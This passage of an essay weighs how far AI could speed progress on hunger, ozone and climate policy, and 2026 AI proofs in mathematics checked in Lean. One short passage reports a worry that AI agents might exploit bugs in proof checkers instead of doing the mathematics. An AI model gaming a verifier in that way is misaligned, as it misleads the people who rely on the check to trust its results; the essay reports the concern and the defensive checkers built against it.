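| Research effort compared with today | Yield after ten years compared with today |
|---|---|
| The same | 1.1 times |
| 10 times | 1.6 times |
| 100 times | 2.8 times |
| 1,000 times | 5 times |

Even a tenfold increase in research would produce as much progress in ten years as the past trend would in more than thirty. But each further tenfold increase multiplies yields by less than 1.8, and the result in the last row may be impossible because a plant can turn only a limited amount of sunlight into grain.

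The formula also assumes that a thousand researchers work a thousand times as fast as one. A large team can search more widely. In its early years, the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines made more than 2,500 crosses between rice plants a year, compared with a few dozen in India's whole national programme, and one of its first crosses became the most important rice variety of the period. But breeders still had to wait for the plants to grow, and the first high-yield rice took about three years from cross to release. An AI system would also have to wait for harvests unless it could predict the results reliably.

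AI might instead find a different route, such as wheat that gets its own nitrogen from the air as beans do. Farmers could then grow large harvests with little fertiliser, which would greatly reduce the conflict between food and clean water. The past trend for ordinary breeding is weak evidence about such a discovery. But entirely new inventions have not reversed the trend elsewhere. Bloom and colleagues found that, even counting such inventions, research productivity across the American economy has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s.

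### Hunger in 2026

At the end of the 1990s, about 815 million people, or 14 per cent of humanity, were undernourished. By 2025 the number had fallen to about 645 million, or 7.8 per cent, according to the World Food Programme's summary of *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026*, a report from five UN agencies. That was the third yearly fall in a row, but the fall of 14 million is well within the uncertainty of the UN's estimate, which ranges from 608 to 696 million. Africa now has more hungry people than any other region.

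People go hungry mainly because they cannot afford food or because a war keeps it from them. A worldwide lack of food explains almost none of this hunger. In the 1990s, when the share of hungry people was nearly twice as high, farms and fisheries already supplied about 75 grams of protein per person per day, by Smil's figures. An adult who weighs 60 kilograms needs about 45. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization expects the 2026 cereal harvest to be the second largest on record, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Fertilizer Disruptions Raise 2027 Food Supply Risks* (2026).

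War causes much of the worst hunger. Balmer (2026), in *War, drought, aid shortfall to fuel hunger in 2026, global report says*, reports that 266 million people in 47 countries and territories faced acute hunger in 2025, twice as many as a decade earlier, and that famine struck Gaza and Sudan. Drought and aid cuts also contributed. The 266 million and 645 million figures use different definitions, and war also makes people poor, so we cannot use them to calculate precisely how much hunger each cause accounts for.

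War can also cut off fertiliser supplies. The Gulf exports a lot of nitrogen fertiliser because it has plenty of natural gas. About 29 per cent of the world's trade in urea, the most common nitrogen fertiliser, is exposed to disruption in the Strait of Hormuz, which was still closed in September 2026 (IFPRI, *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure*, 2026). *Failure to activate Hormuz fertilizer plan could trigger food crisis* (Wongcha-um and Ghoshal, 2026) reported in October that a UN official feared a food crisis in parts of Asia and Africa unless the United States and Iran agreed within weeks to let shipments through. Haber's process ended farmers' dependence on Chilean saltpetre, but many now depend on gas and shipping lanes that a war can close.

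Poverty is the wider cause of hunger. Nearly one person in three cannot afford a healthy diet, according to UNICEF's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026). Better crops can help, because many of the poorest people are farmers, and low yields are a large part of why they are poor. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, yields and fertiliser use are both low, so a farmer would gain far more from an extra bag of nitrogen fertiliser than a Chinese farmer would lose by giving it up. The African farmer mostly needs the money to buy it, a road to bring it in and a buyer for the extra grain.

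## The ozone layer and the climate: research that made agreement cheaper

Ammonia, the raw material of nitrogen fertiliser, was also one of the first refrigerants, and a leak could kill the people in the room. Around 1930 chemists found safer gases for refrigerators, but these later turned out to destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to phase them out. Although the two problems seem similar, governments have had much less success with the greenhouse gases that warm the climate.

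### A safe refrigerant and its side effect

The new gases were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. They do not burn, are barely toxic and hardly react with anything, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners and, above all, spray cans. They moved the frontier, as in the clinic example, by letting people keep food cold with less risk of fire or poisoning in the kitchen.

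Their stability was also the source of the trouble. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would survive long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and free their chlorine. Each chlorine atom would then go through two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys a molecule of ozone (O₃). The second releases the chlorine atom unchanged, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Researchers had linked ozone loss to skin cancer only three years earlier.

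When Molina and Rowland published, nobody had measured any damage, and an executive at DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the hypothesis was "purely speculative". The damage had already begun. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* (2026) uses computer models to show that ozone in the upper stratosphere fell between 1950 and 1964 by about 11 times as much as natural variation would explain. Molina and Rowland worked from chemistry alone, so a capable enough researcher, human or machine, might have given the same warning decades sooner.

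The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) describes in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* how American consumers then cut their purchases of spray cans by more than half. In 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most spray cans. Neither step cost much, because people could easily do without the cans. European governments refused to follow. Britain earned a lot from exporting CFCs, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest producers.

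In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 per cent since 1957. Molina and Rowland had not foreseen this "hole". It forms because clouds in the very cold air over the pole help chlorine destroy ozone much faster.

### Why governments agreed

The hole changed public opinion, and companies' interests were changing too. In 1986, after American producers had made progress on safe substitutes, DuPont endorsed an international limit on CFCs. Sunstein thinks DuPont probably cared about its reputation and saw a chance to sell the substitutes, since CFCs were not especially profitable. European officials suspected that American companies had already developed substitutes in secret.

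President Reagan's advisers were still divided over how strictly to limit CFCs. A memo by a White House economist helped settle the argument. Moore (1987), in *Ozone Background Paper*, estimated that freezing CFC use and then cutting it by 20 per cent would prevent about 993,000 deaths from skin cancer among Americans alive at the time or born by 2075. He valued those lives at $1.3 trillion and put the cost at no more than $13 billion, or "much less" if substitutes turned out cheaper than expected. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later estimated the finished treaty's effects on the United States.

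| Who cuts CFCs | Benefit to the United States (billions of 1985 dollars) | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 1,373 | 21 |
| All the countries in the treaty | 3,575 | 21 |

Even if the estimated benefits were sixty times too high, the United States would still have gained by acting alone. The estimate may well have been too high, because the EPA counted deaths as far ahead as 2165 and Moore assumed that people would not change their behaviour, for example by staying out of the sun. A rougher estimate for the whole world, which Sunstein builds from a 1997 Canadian study, runs only to 2060 and puts the benefits at about five times the costs.

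Cutting CFCs was therefore not a prisoners' dilemma for the United States, unlike the race between AI companies. The United States still wanted a treaty, because other countries' cuts would more than double its benefit. The EPA expected half the ozone layer to disappear by 2100 without controls, and almost as much if only the United States acted.

Other countries had less to gain. Skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin, and India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had produced more than 90 per cent of the CFCs. Governments dealt with these conflicts by bargaining, and signed a treaty in Montreal in September 1987. Rich countries would halve their use by 1998, a compromise between the American proposal of a 95 per cent cut and the European proposal of a freeze. Poor countries had an extra ten years before their cuts began, and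 a fund that started with $400 million helped pay for the change. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that did not comply. Benedick (2005), a former American negotiator, testified to the Senate that senators had ratified the treaty unanimously.

Three years later in London, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000. By then, Imperial Chemical Industries had seen the commercial opportunity in substitutes, and Britain had dropped its opposition.

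Research thus made agreement cheaper, but the prospect of agreement also encouraged the research. The American spray-can ban gave companies a reason to look for substitutes, and DuPont was keener to develop them if the whole world would have to buy them. An AI system that could quickly design new refrigerants would have shortened the search, but without the treaty many manufacturers would have had no reason to stop using the old ones.

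### Slow recovery and the next side effect

Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of the substances that deplete ozone, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because some CFCs last a century or more. The UN's World Meteorological Organization (WMO) reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from a 2022 assessment and assume that current policies continue.

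The size of the hole in any one year depends heavily on the weather. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026), the American government's ocean and atmosphere agency, attributes its size to unusually strong winds circling Antarctica. The 2026 hole averaged 25 million square kilometres during its peak season, and would have been up to 3.5 million larger if the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000.

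New sources of damage could delay the recovery. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because negotiators expected their use to decline and only 0.5 per cent to leak. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study that found about 3.6 per cent now leaks and use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. At this rate, recovery outside the polar regions could take about seven years longer. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* (2025) estimates that ambitious growth in rocket launches would reduce ozone outside the polar regions by 0.29 per cent, about as much as the layer has been regaining each decade.

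Many manufacturers switched to substitutes called hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not damage the ozone layer but are very powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments extended the Montreal treaty to HFCs with the Kigali Amendment, which 164 parties have now ratified, according to WMO. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) estimates that the amendment will prevent 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

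Each round of research on refrigerants has left a smaller problem than the one before. Some of the replacements for HFCs are old refrigerants, such as propane, which burns, and ammonia, which is poisonous. Engineers therefore face the conflict that CFCs once removed, but better seals and smaller quantities of gas have made it much milder.

The treaty also depends on countries reporting honestly. Scientists measure more HFC-23, an especially potent greenhouse gas, in the atmosphere than countries' reports account for. When the parties met in Kigali in November 2026, they asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily. They did agree on $695 million to help poorer countries over the next three years, about half of it left over from earlier contributions.

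### Why the climate looked like a worse bargain

When governments tried to do the same for greenhouse gases, the terms looked much worse to the United States. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, it would have had to cut emissions to 7 per cent below their 1990 level by about 2010. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer thought this would most likely cost the country $325 billion, about 15 times the estimate for CFCs. Their estimates ranged from $91 billion, if countries could freely trade the right to emit, to $852 billion if they could not. Influential studies also found that the United States would get back less than it spent, even if every country kept its promise. The United States never ratified the treaty.

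Many countries that did ratify had promised little. Russia agreed to keep its emissions to their 1990 level when they were already 30 per cent lower, and it could sell the unused allowance. China and India had no emissions limits. Sunstein concludes that governments mostly followed their own interests on both ozone and climate. The lawyer Daniel Magraw objected, in comments summarised in a 2011 version of Sunstein's article, that the comparison plays down important differences between the two problems and that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable. His second objection has some merit, because estimates of climate damage have changed a great deal.

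Bilal and Känzig (2025), in *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay for Itself?*, estimate that each tonne of carbon dioxide does $226 of harm to the United States alone and $216 to the European Union. Any cut that costs less per tonne than this would pay for itself even if nobody else cut anything, and they calculate that such cuts could eliminate more than 80 per cent of each economy's emissions. If they are right, most of the climate problem has the same structure for large economies as the ozone problem did.

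The result depends on an earlier estimate by Bilal and Känzig (2024). In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, they estimate that each degree of warming eventually lowers world output by more than 20 per cent, about ten times the usual figure. They examined what happened after natural swings in global temperature, which are more closely linked to extreme weather than swings in one country's temperature are. These swings are small and brief, so they are uncertain evidence about the effects of lasting warming.

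Suppose the conventional estimates are closer to the truth, so that a tonne does $20 of harm to the country that emits it and $200 to the world. A country then gains from a cut that costs $10 a tonne even if it acts alone. If the cut costs $100, it is worth making only if others do the same, and each country is tempted to leave the work to the rest. Research that lowers the cost from $100 to $10 makes the cut worthwhile even for a selfish country, so nobody's values have to change.

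### What cheap clean power has changed

Solar power and batteries have become much cheaper since 2010. The International Renewable Energy Agency found that power from a new large solar farm cost more than 40 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and 4.3 cents in 2024. Lithium-ion battery packs cost over $1,000 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2010. The research company BloombergNEF put the average at $108 in 2025, and at $70 for packs that store power for the grid.

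Solar farms need batteries to supply electricity at night. The energy think tank Ember estimated in late 2025 that storing a kilowatt-hour in a large battery cost about 6.5 cents. If a solar farm stores half of its output for the evening, storage adds about 3.3 cents to the average cost of a kilowatt-hour, bringing it to 7.6 cents. At that cost, solar can compete with a new coal or gas plant in many countries, though this much storage would not cover a dark northern winter.

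Some people now switch to solar power without any treaty. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, according to Ember, largely because grid power was expensive and unreliable. Lower emissions were a by-product for the families and factories that bought them.

Some economies have also grown while their emissions fell. Britain's emissions have roughly halved since 1990, while its economy has grown by more than three-quarters. The Global Carbon Project, a network of scientists, counted 35 countries whose emissions fell over the last decade while their economies grew, about twice as many as in the decade before. But global emissions are still rising. Fossil fuels and cement released a record 38.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about 1 per cent more than in 2024. If the world economy grows by 3 per cent a year, total emissions will fall only if emissions per dollar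 of output fall faster than that.

### What cheap clean power leaves unsolved

Clean power needs land, and the people who live there may want to use it differently. SunZia, a 550-mile transmission line built to bring wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, was first proposed in 2006, and construction began only in 2023. Native American tribes sued over its route through a valley they consider sacred. Cheaper turbines do not settle a dispute like this. A planner with better maps might find another route, or cheaper underground cables might preserve the view, but the tribes' claim could still conflict with the demand for clean power.

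Existing plants are a second difficulty. A new solar farm that sells power at 4.3 cents will undercut a new coal plant that needs 7 cents to cover its costs. But if the coal plant is already built and its fuel costs 3 cents, the owner will keep running it. In a 2019 study in *Nature*, Tong and colleagues estimated that the power plants, factories, vehicles and other equipment then in use would emit 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over their normal lives, about 17 years of emissions at today's rate. To avoid those emissions, somebody has to make clean power cheaper than the fuel alone or pay the owners to close early.

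Heavy industry is harder still. Steel and cement need temperatures that are expensive to reach with electricity, and cement also releases carbon dioxide from the rock itself:

CaCO₃ → CaO + CO₂

Every tonne of pure limestone gives off 440 kilograms of carbon dioxide when heated in a kiln, even if the kiln runs on solar power. Manufacturers can capture the gas or use a different recipe, but both usually cost more today. The main obstacle is the lack of a cheap method, so research could help a great deal.

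High interest rates are a further obstacle for poor countries, because nearly all the cost of solar power comes at the start. A company that borrows for 25 years at 5 per cent interest pays back 7.1 per cent of the loan each year, while one that borrows at 12 per cent pays 12.7 per cent. At the higher rate, the same panels in the same sunshine produce electricity that costs nearly 80 per cent more. In 2024 rich countries promised to raise $300 billion a year by 2035 for climate action in poorer countries, which had asked for much more.

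Finally, the carbon dioxide that people have already emitted will keep the planet warm for centuries. Lowering the temperature by a tenth of a degree would require removing roughly 220 billion tonnes, which would cost $22 trillion at $100 a tonne. Machines that take the gas from the air cost several times as much per tonne today. They could improve a lot, because the minimum energy physically required is only about 120 kilowatt-hours a tonne, or $5 worth of solar power. But even if removal became cheap, customers who cared only about themselves would have no reason to buy it, so governments would still have to agree on who pays.

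### The claim that AI will fix the climate

Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, has listed "fixing the climate" among AI's future achievements. Some people go further and argue that the world should build AI faster now, even if this raises emissions, because the resulting system will solve the problem. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), a philosophy paper, cites Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who favoured committing fully to data centres because "we are never going to meet our climate goals anyway".

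The paper gives two main replies. The first is that nobody has good reason to expect a sufficiently capable system soon, and a late solution would be of little use. This reply is weaker now because AI has improved greatly since the paper was written. The second is that problems like climate change are hard because they need "massive coordination" among people who usually act in their own short-term interest. A solution would have to be effective, affordable, quick and morally acceptable to everybody, and perhaps none exists.

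The second reply is right about the difficulty but sets too high a standard. Not everyone found the Montreal treaty acceptable at first. It succeeded because substitutes made the sacrifice small, and because payments and trade restrictions brought in most of those who still objected. An AI system that invented cheap carbon-free cement would likewise reduce the sacrifice needed to cut emissions, without having to persuade anyone to be less selfish.

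*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* also warns that speeding up AI could worsen climate change to the point of human extinction. The likely emissions are far too small for that. In 2025 the International Energy Agency expected electricity use by data centres to cause 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2035 in its main scenario, and 500 million if AI grew much faster. If the gap between the scenarios widens steadily over ten years, faster growth adds about a billion tonnes, or ten days of the world's present emissions. An AI system that brought the end of all emissions forward by two weeks would more than offset those extra emissions.

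Schmidt's premise is more dangerous than the data centres. If governments gave up on their climate goals because they expected AI to solve the problem, and this made emissions 5 per cent higher for ten years, the extra emissions would total 19 billion tonnes. The better arguments against hurrying are about the safety of AI itself.

### Emissions that AI could avoid and emissions it causes

Data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total, according to the IEA. The agency expected this to more than double, to 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, mainly because of AI. Two studies from 2025 compare emissions from data centres with the emissions AI could prevent elsewhere.

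| Billions of tonnes a year in 2035 | Avoided with AI | Caused by data centres |
|---|---|---|
| IEA | 1.4 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Stern and colleagues | 3.2–5.4 | 0.4–1.6 |

The IEA's figure for avoided emissions covers existing uses of AI, such as running factories and buildings more efficiently, but leaves out any new discoveries. The agency assumed that companies everywhere would adopt these uses, and warned that nothing currently ensures they will. Cheaper energy services may also lead people to use more of them.

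The economist Nicholas Stern and his colleagues, in *Green and intelligent*, looked at only three sectors but assumed larger changes in each. They attribute 1.8 billion tonnes of emissions cuts to better use of solar and wind power, 0.5 to 0.6 billion to cars, and 0.9 to 3.0 billion to replacing meat and dairy with alternative proteins. Food therefore accounts for nearly all the gap between their low and high totals. To reach the high figure, AI would have to make the alternatives good and cheap enough, and many people would have to choose them over beef.

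Estimates of harm depend on how fast demand for AI grows and how clean its electricity is. In 2024 data centres caused about 430 grams of carbon dioxide emissions per kilowatt-hour they used. If that rate did not improve, using 945 terawatt-hours would cause about 410 million tonnes. Emissions rise when companies build their own gas plants because the grid cannot supply them quickly enough, and fall when companies pay for new solar or nuclear plants.

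Both studies find that AI could prevent more emissions than it causes, but this only weakly supports building data centres faster. Much of the reduction would come from fairly small programs that forecast the wind or adjust a furnace, while much of the new electricity would run chatbots and other services. Oil companies can also use AI to find and extract more oil. Building data centres faster would help the climate mainly if larger AI systems made discoveries that neither study counts.

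### Knowledge, cost and conflict of interest

Ignorance of the danger explains little of why the world responded differently to ozone loss and climate change. In 1896, 78 years before anyone warned about CFCs, a scientist described how carbon dioxide could warm the planet. Doubts about how large the damage would be did more to delay action on both problems.

In the 1990s, agreement was harder to reach on the climate than on the ozone layer mostly because of cost. CFCs were a small part of the economy, and replacing them was cheap. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, and nothing else could do so at a similar price. The alternatives were expensive largely because nobody yet knew how to make solar panels and batteries as cheaply as factories do now. Research has since removed much of this obstacle for electricity, and advanced AI could plausibly do the same for cement, steel and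 carbon removal.

Conflict of interest was the smaller part of the problem then, but its share has grown. DuPont and Imperial Chemical Industries could sell the substitutes for CFCs, so better substitutes turned them from opponents into supporters. A coal miner or a country that lives on oil exports usually cannot make a similar switch. Cheaper solar power increases their losses and gives them more reason to resist. They might accept payment, as poor countries did at Montreal. A world with cheap clean energy could afford it, much as Drexler's rivals could share their gains, but the governments that would have to pay have so far been slow to offer.

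## Mathematics in 2026: discovery where nobody loses

Hardly anyone is worse off when a mathematician proves a theorem, whereas cheap solar power can put coal miners out of work. A proof also needs no clinical trial, harvest or building permit. Mathematics requires little besides intelligence and computers, so if more intelligence speeds up any field of research, it should speed up mathematics. In 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

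### What AI proved

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. The model therefore solved or made progress on about one problem in eleven. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

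The Riemann hypothesis took much more human guidance. Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are spread among the other numbers. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have long had a formula that estimates how many there are below any given number. There are 455,052,511 primes below ten billion, and the formula's estimate is about 3,100 too high. Riemann proposed that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. If they do, the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which is 100,000 for ten billion.

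AI systems made partial progress first. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) announced that Claude had raised the share of these zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. In October, an AI proved a weaker version of the hypothesis. Then, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a full proof that he had found with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites reports that Alpöge guided Claude through repeated attempts for months, and that the argument draws on most of the number theory people had developed over the last 50 years.

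Three days later Anthropic released an AI-written proof that VP is not equal to VNP, and OpenAI followed with another, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog. The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns how many additions and multiplications a calculation needs. For a square of four numbers, with a and b above c and d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger squares both formulas have many more terms, but the determinant has a shortcut, so computing it for a square with 100 rows takes fewer than a million steps. The new proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The number of steps needed to compute it must grow faster than any fixed power of the number of rows.

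On 2 December Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which dates from the 1980s. An ordinary whole number splits into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. If √−5 is allowed, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). Mathematicians use an object called a class group to measure how badly the rule fails, and the conjecture predicts how often each kind of class group occurs. According to Radar Digital, a team of AI agents did the work with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

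### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians can trust these results quickly because many come with a proof that a computer can check. The most popular tool for this is Lean, which *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes as a programming language for precise definitions, statements and proofs. A textbook author might write that the sum of two even numbers is obviously even. A Lean user has to define an even number as twice some whole number, call the two numbers 2m and 2n, and justify each step that turns 2m + 2n into 2(m + n). A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if the rules of logic allow it. Users can also use Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked.

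A proof can pass Lean's kernel and still mislead people, as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so an author who carelessly writes "natural numbers" instead has stated something false. About 45 per cent of OpenAI's papers came with Lean code, but in about 38 of 290 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

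Someone also has to compile the code and check that it proves the intended statement without exploiting a bug in the kernel. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported doing all this within about a day of Alpöge's announcement (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, and several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

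Two of those checkers come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains why he wrote one of them. AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being told to.

Other sciences have no test this easy to run and reliable. If an AI model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 100, the chance that at least one of 500 independent attempts is correct is more than 99 per cent, and Lean can pick it out. A chemist with 500 possible drugs, five of which work, would have to test them on cells, animals and people to find those five.

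Lean proofs can be extremely long, however.

| Theorem | Length of the written proof | Lines of Lean code |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture (disproved) | 18 pages | 1.2 million |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | About 130 pages in 1995 | 13 million |
| Riemann hypothesis | More than 250,000 pages | 17 million |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Thousands of journal pages | 43.1 million |

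Written proofs are shorter partly because they cite earlier work. According to the research group Epoch AI, the 18-page proof grew so much mainly because it used a deep result that nobody had yet put into Lean. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory compiling the code for Fermat's Last Theorem, and he needed a machine with 96 processor cores.

The extra length can expose human mistakes. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in a published argument that the original proof relied on, and used a different argument to avoid it. About a hundred mathematicians had written the original proof over several decades.

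### Proofs that nobody yet understands

Alpöge did not publish an ordinary paper with his Riemann proof. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at two minutes a page, eight hours a day, would take nearly three years.

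Mathematicians differ over how much this matters. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability", and Lean supplies both. Others mainly want to know why a theorem is true, because the reason often helps them prove the next one. Aaronson expects extracting the ideas from the Riemann proof to take years. After another of Alpöge's results, the mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that the formal check made people confident in the statement, but that the effort to digest the proof had "just begun".

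Better AI will probably also write better explanations, and some AI proofs are already readable. Human experts have worked through the October proof of the weaker Riemann result, and one of them called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). But no program can certify that an explanation is clear the way Lean can certify that a proof is correct, so people will have to judge the explanations themselves. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results.

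Papers without Lean code still need reviewers. OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts less than 24 hours after posting them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). All three contained a sign error, and none had been checked in Lean. About 400 of the 722 papers had no Lean code. At a week per paper, one referee would need about eight years to review them. AI can also help with reviewing. In the week of the Riemann announcement, a mathematician's own 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis appeared online, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

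Some enthusiasts want AI to put all of mathematics into Lean as fast as possible. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support the aim but warn that rushed work would probably do "lasting damage". One danger is that nobody may check the definitions carefully. For example, the Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of essential code in a library that AI wrote, including definitions of the groups. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups.

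### Choosing questions and sharing credit

OpenAI's model did not decide which 4,000 problems to try. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at the company, said in The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) that people solve a problem as part of a larger programme, whereas the models "don't have broader agendas". Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing, expects mathematicians to spend more time setting directions and judging which ideas are deep. No checker can do either for them. Epoch AI asked mathematicians for their opinions to rank open problems by importance for *About FrontierMath*.

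But human judgement about what to work on can also be wrong. The result Abouzaid discussed was the construction of an object that, according to an influential 1996 paper, could not exist. That claim probably discouraged people from looking for it. Philip Engel, another mathematician, said that without AI "maybe we all would have died not knowing the answer". If an AI system is cheap enough to run on thousands of problems, it can also try the ones that experts have given up on.

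Credit stays scarce however many theorems AI proves, because being first is a positional good, like owning the highest house on a hill. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had settled a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The model proved that the equations can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that the proof was only the second solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

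Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had by then spent almost a year working with Alpöge on related problems, using both Claude and OpenAI's models. The programmer Simon Willison writes that the two heard rumours, contacted OpenAI and learned that it had a team taking a similar approach. Buckmaster accused the company of unfair conduct, and OpenAI denied all the allegations. Buckmaster and Alpöge had themselves started from an idea that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had explored for several years.

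Mathematics therefore has losers, though their losses are small compared with a coal town's. Everyone can use a theorem, no matter who proved it first. Some mathematicians may also lose work they love, and Romero thinks they are watching their field die. A few discoveries can harm the public too, such as the weaknesses in widely used encryption that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026.

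### Questions that no program can answer

No intelligence that works by computation can solve every mathematical problem. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run for ever. Suppose that such a program, H, existed. A programmer could then write another program, D, that takes the text of any program, uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it runs for ever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run for ever. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

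Mathematicians call such questions undecidable. Kurt Gödel had proved a related limit in 1931. If a computer can list a system's axioms, and they are consistent and strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, some true statements about whole numbers have no proof in that system. This applies to Lean too. People can add axioms, but the larger system will also have unprovable truths.

These limits are narrower than they sound. Turing ruled out a single method that works for every program, but people can still settle the question for particular programs, as they have for the checkers with their own correctness proofs. Checking a finished Lean proof takes a finite number of steps, although searching for a proof may never end. Undecidability gives little support to the claim that advanced AI will leave most of humanity's problems unsolved, because ending malaria, for example, does not require a method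 that answers every possible question.

### From theorems to practical problems

The results of 2026 are strong evidence of a high marginal return to intelligence in mathematics, meaning that more intelligence gets much more done even if everything else stays the same. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an OpenAI model found new results on ten open problems in August, using computing that would have cost a customer about $2,000 in total. But this return depends on missing knowledge being almost the only obstacle, and all 17 UN goals face other major obstacles. For example, some farmers can't afford fertiliser, and some clinics run out of lenacapavir.

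Even a great theorem may change little in practice. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller found a fast way to test whether a number is prime, as encryption software must, but the test was guaranteed to work only if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis was true. Alpöge's proof covers that form. But the guaranteed version of the test may need about 950,000 rounds for a 300-digit number. Software can use 40 random rounds instead, which pass a non-prime number less than once in a trillion trillion times, so programmers have no reason to switch. Engineers likewise designed aircraft with approximate solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations long before anyone knew that the equations could break down.

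Other mathematics has eased a trade-off in medicine. An MRI scanner builds an image from many measurements, so a sharper image used to require the patient to lie still for longer. Around 2005, Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg, Terence Tao and David Donoho showed that a computer can often reconstruct an image from far fewer measurements than people had thought necessary. In 2017, after more than a decade of engineering and testing, American regulators approved scanners that used the method, and patients could then have shorter scans without worse images.

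Proof checking may turn out to be more useful than most of the theorems. Programmers can use the same methods to prove that the software in a pacemaker or a power station meets its specification. This used to take so much expert labour that few companies attempted it, and AI could make it routine. People would still have to write the specification and decide, for example, how fast a pacemaker should let a patient's heart beat during exercise.

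## New medicines: how much faster thinking speeds up cures

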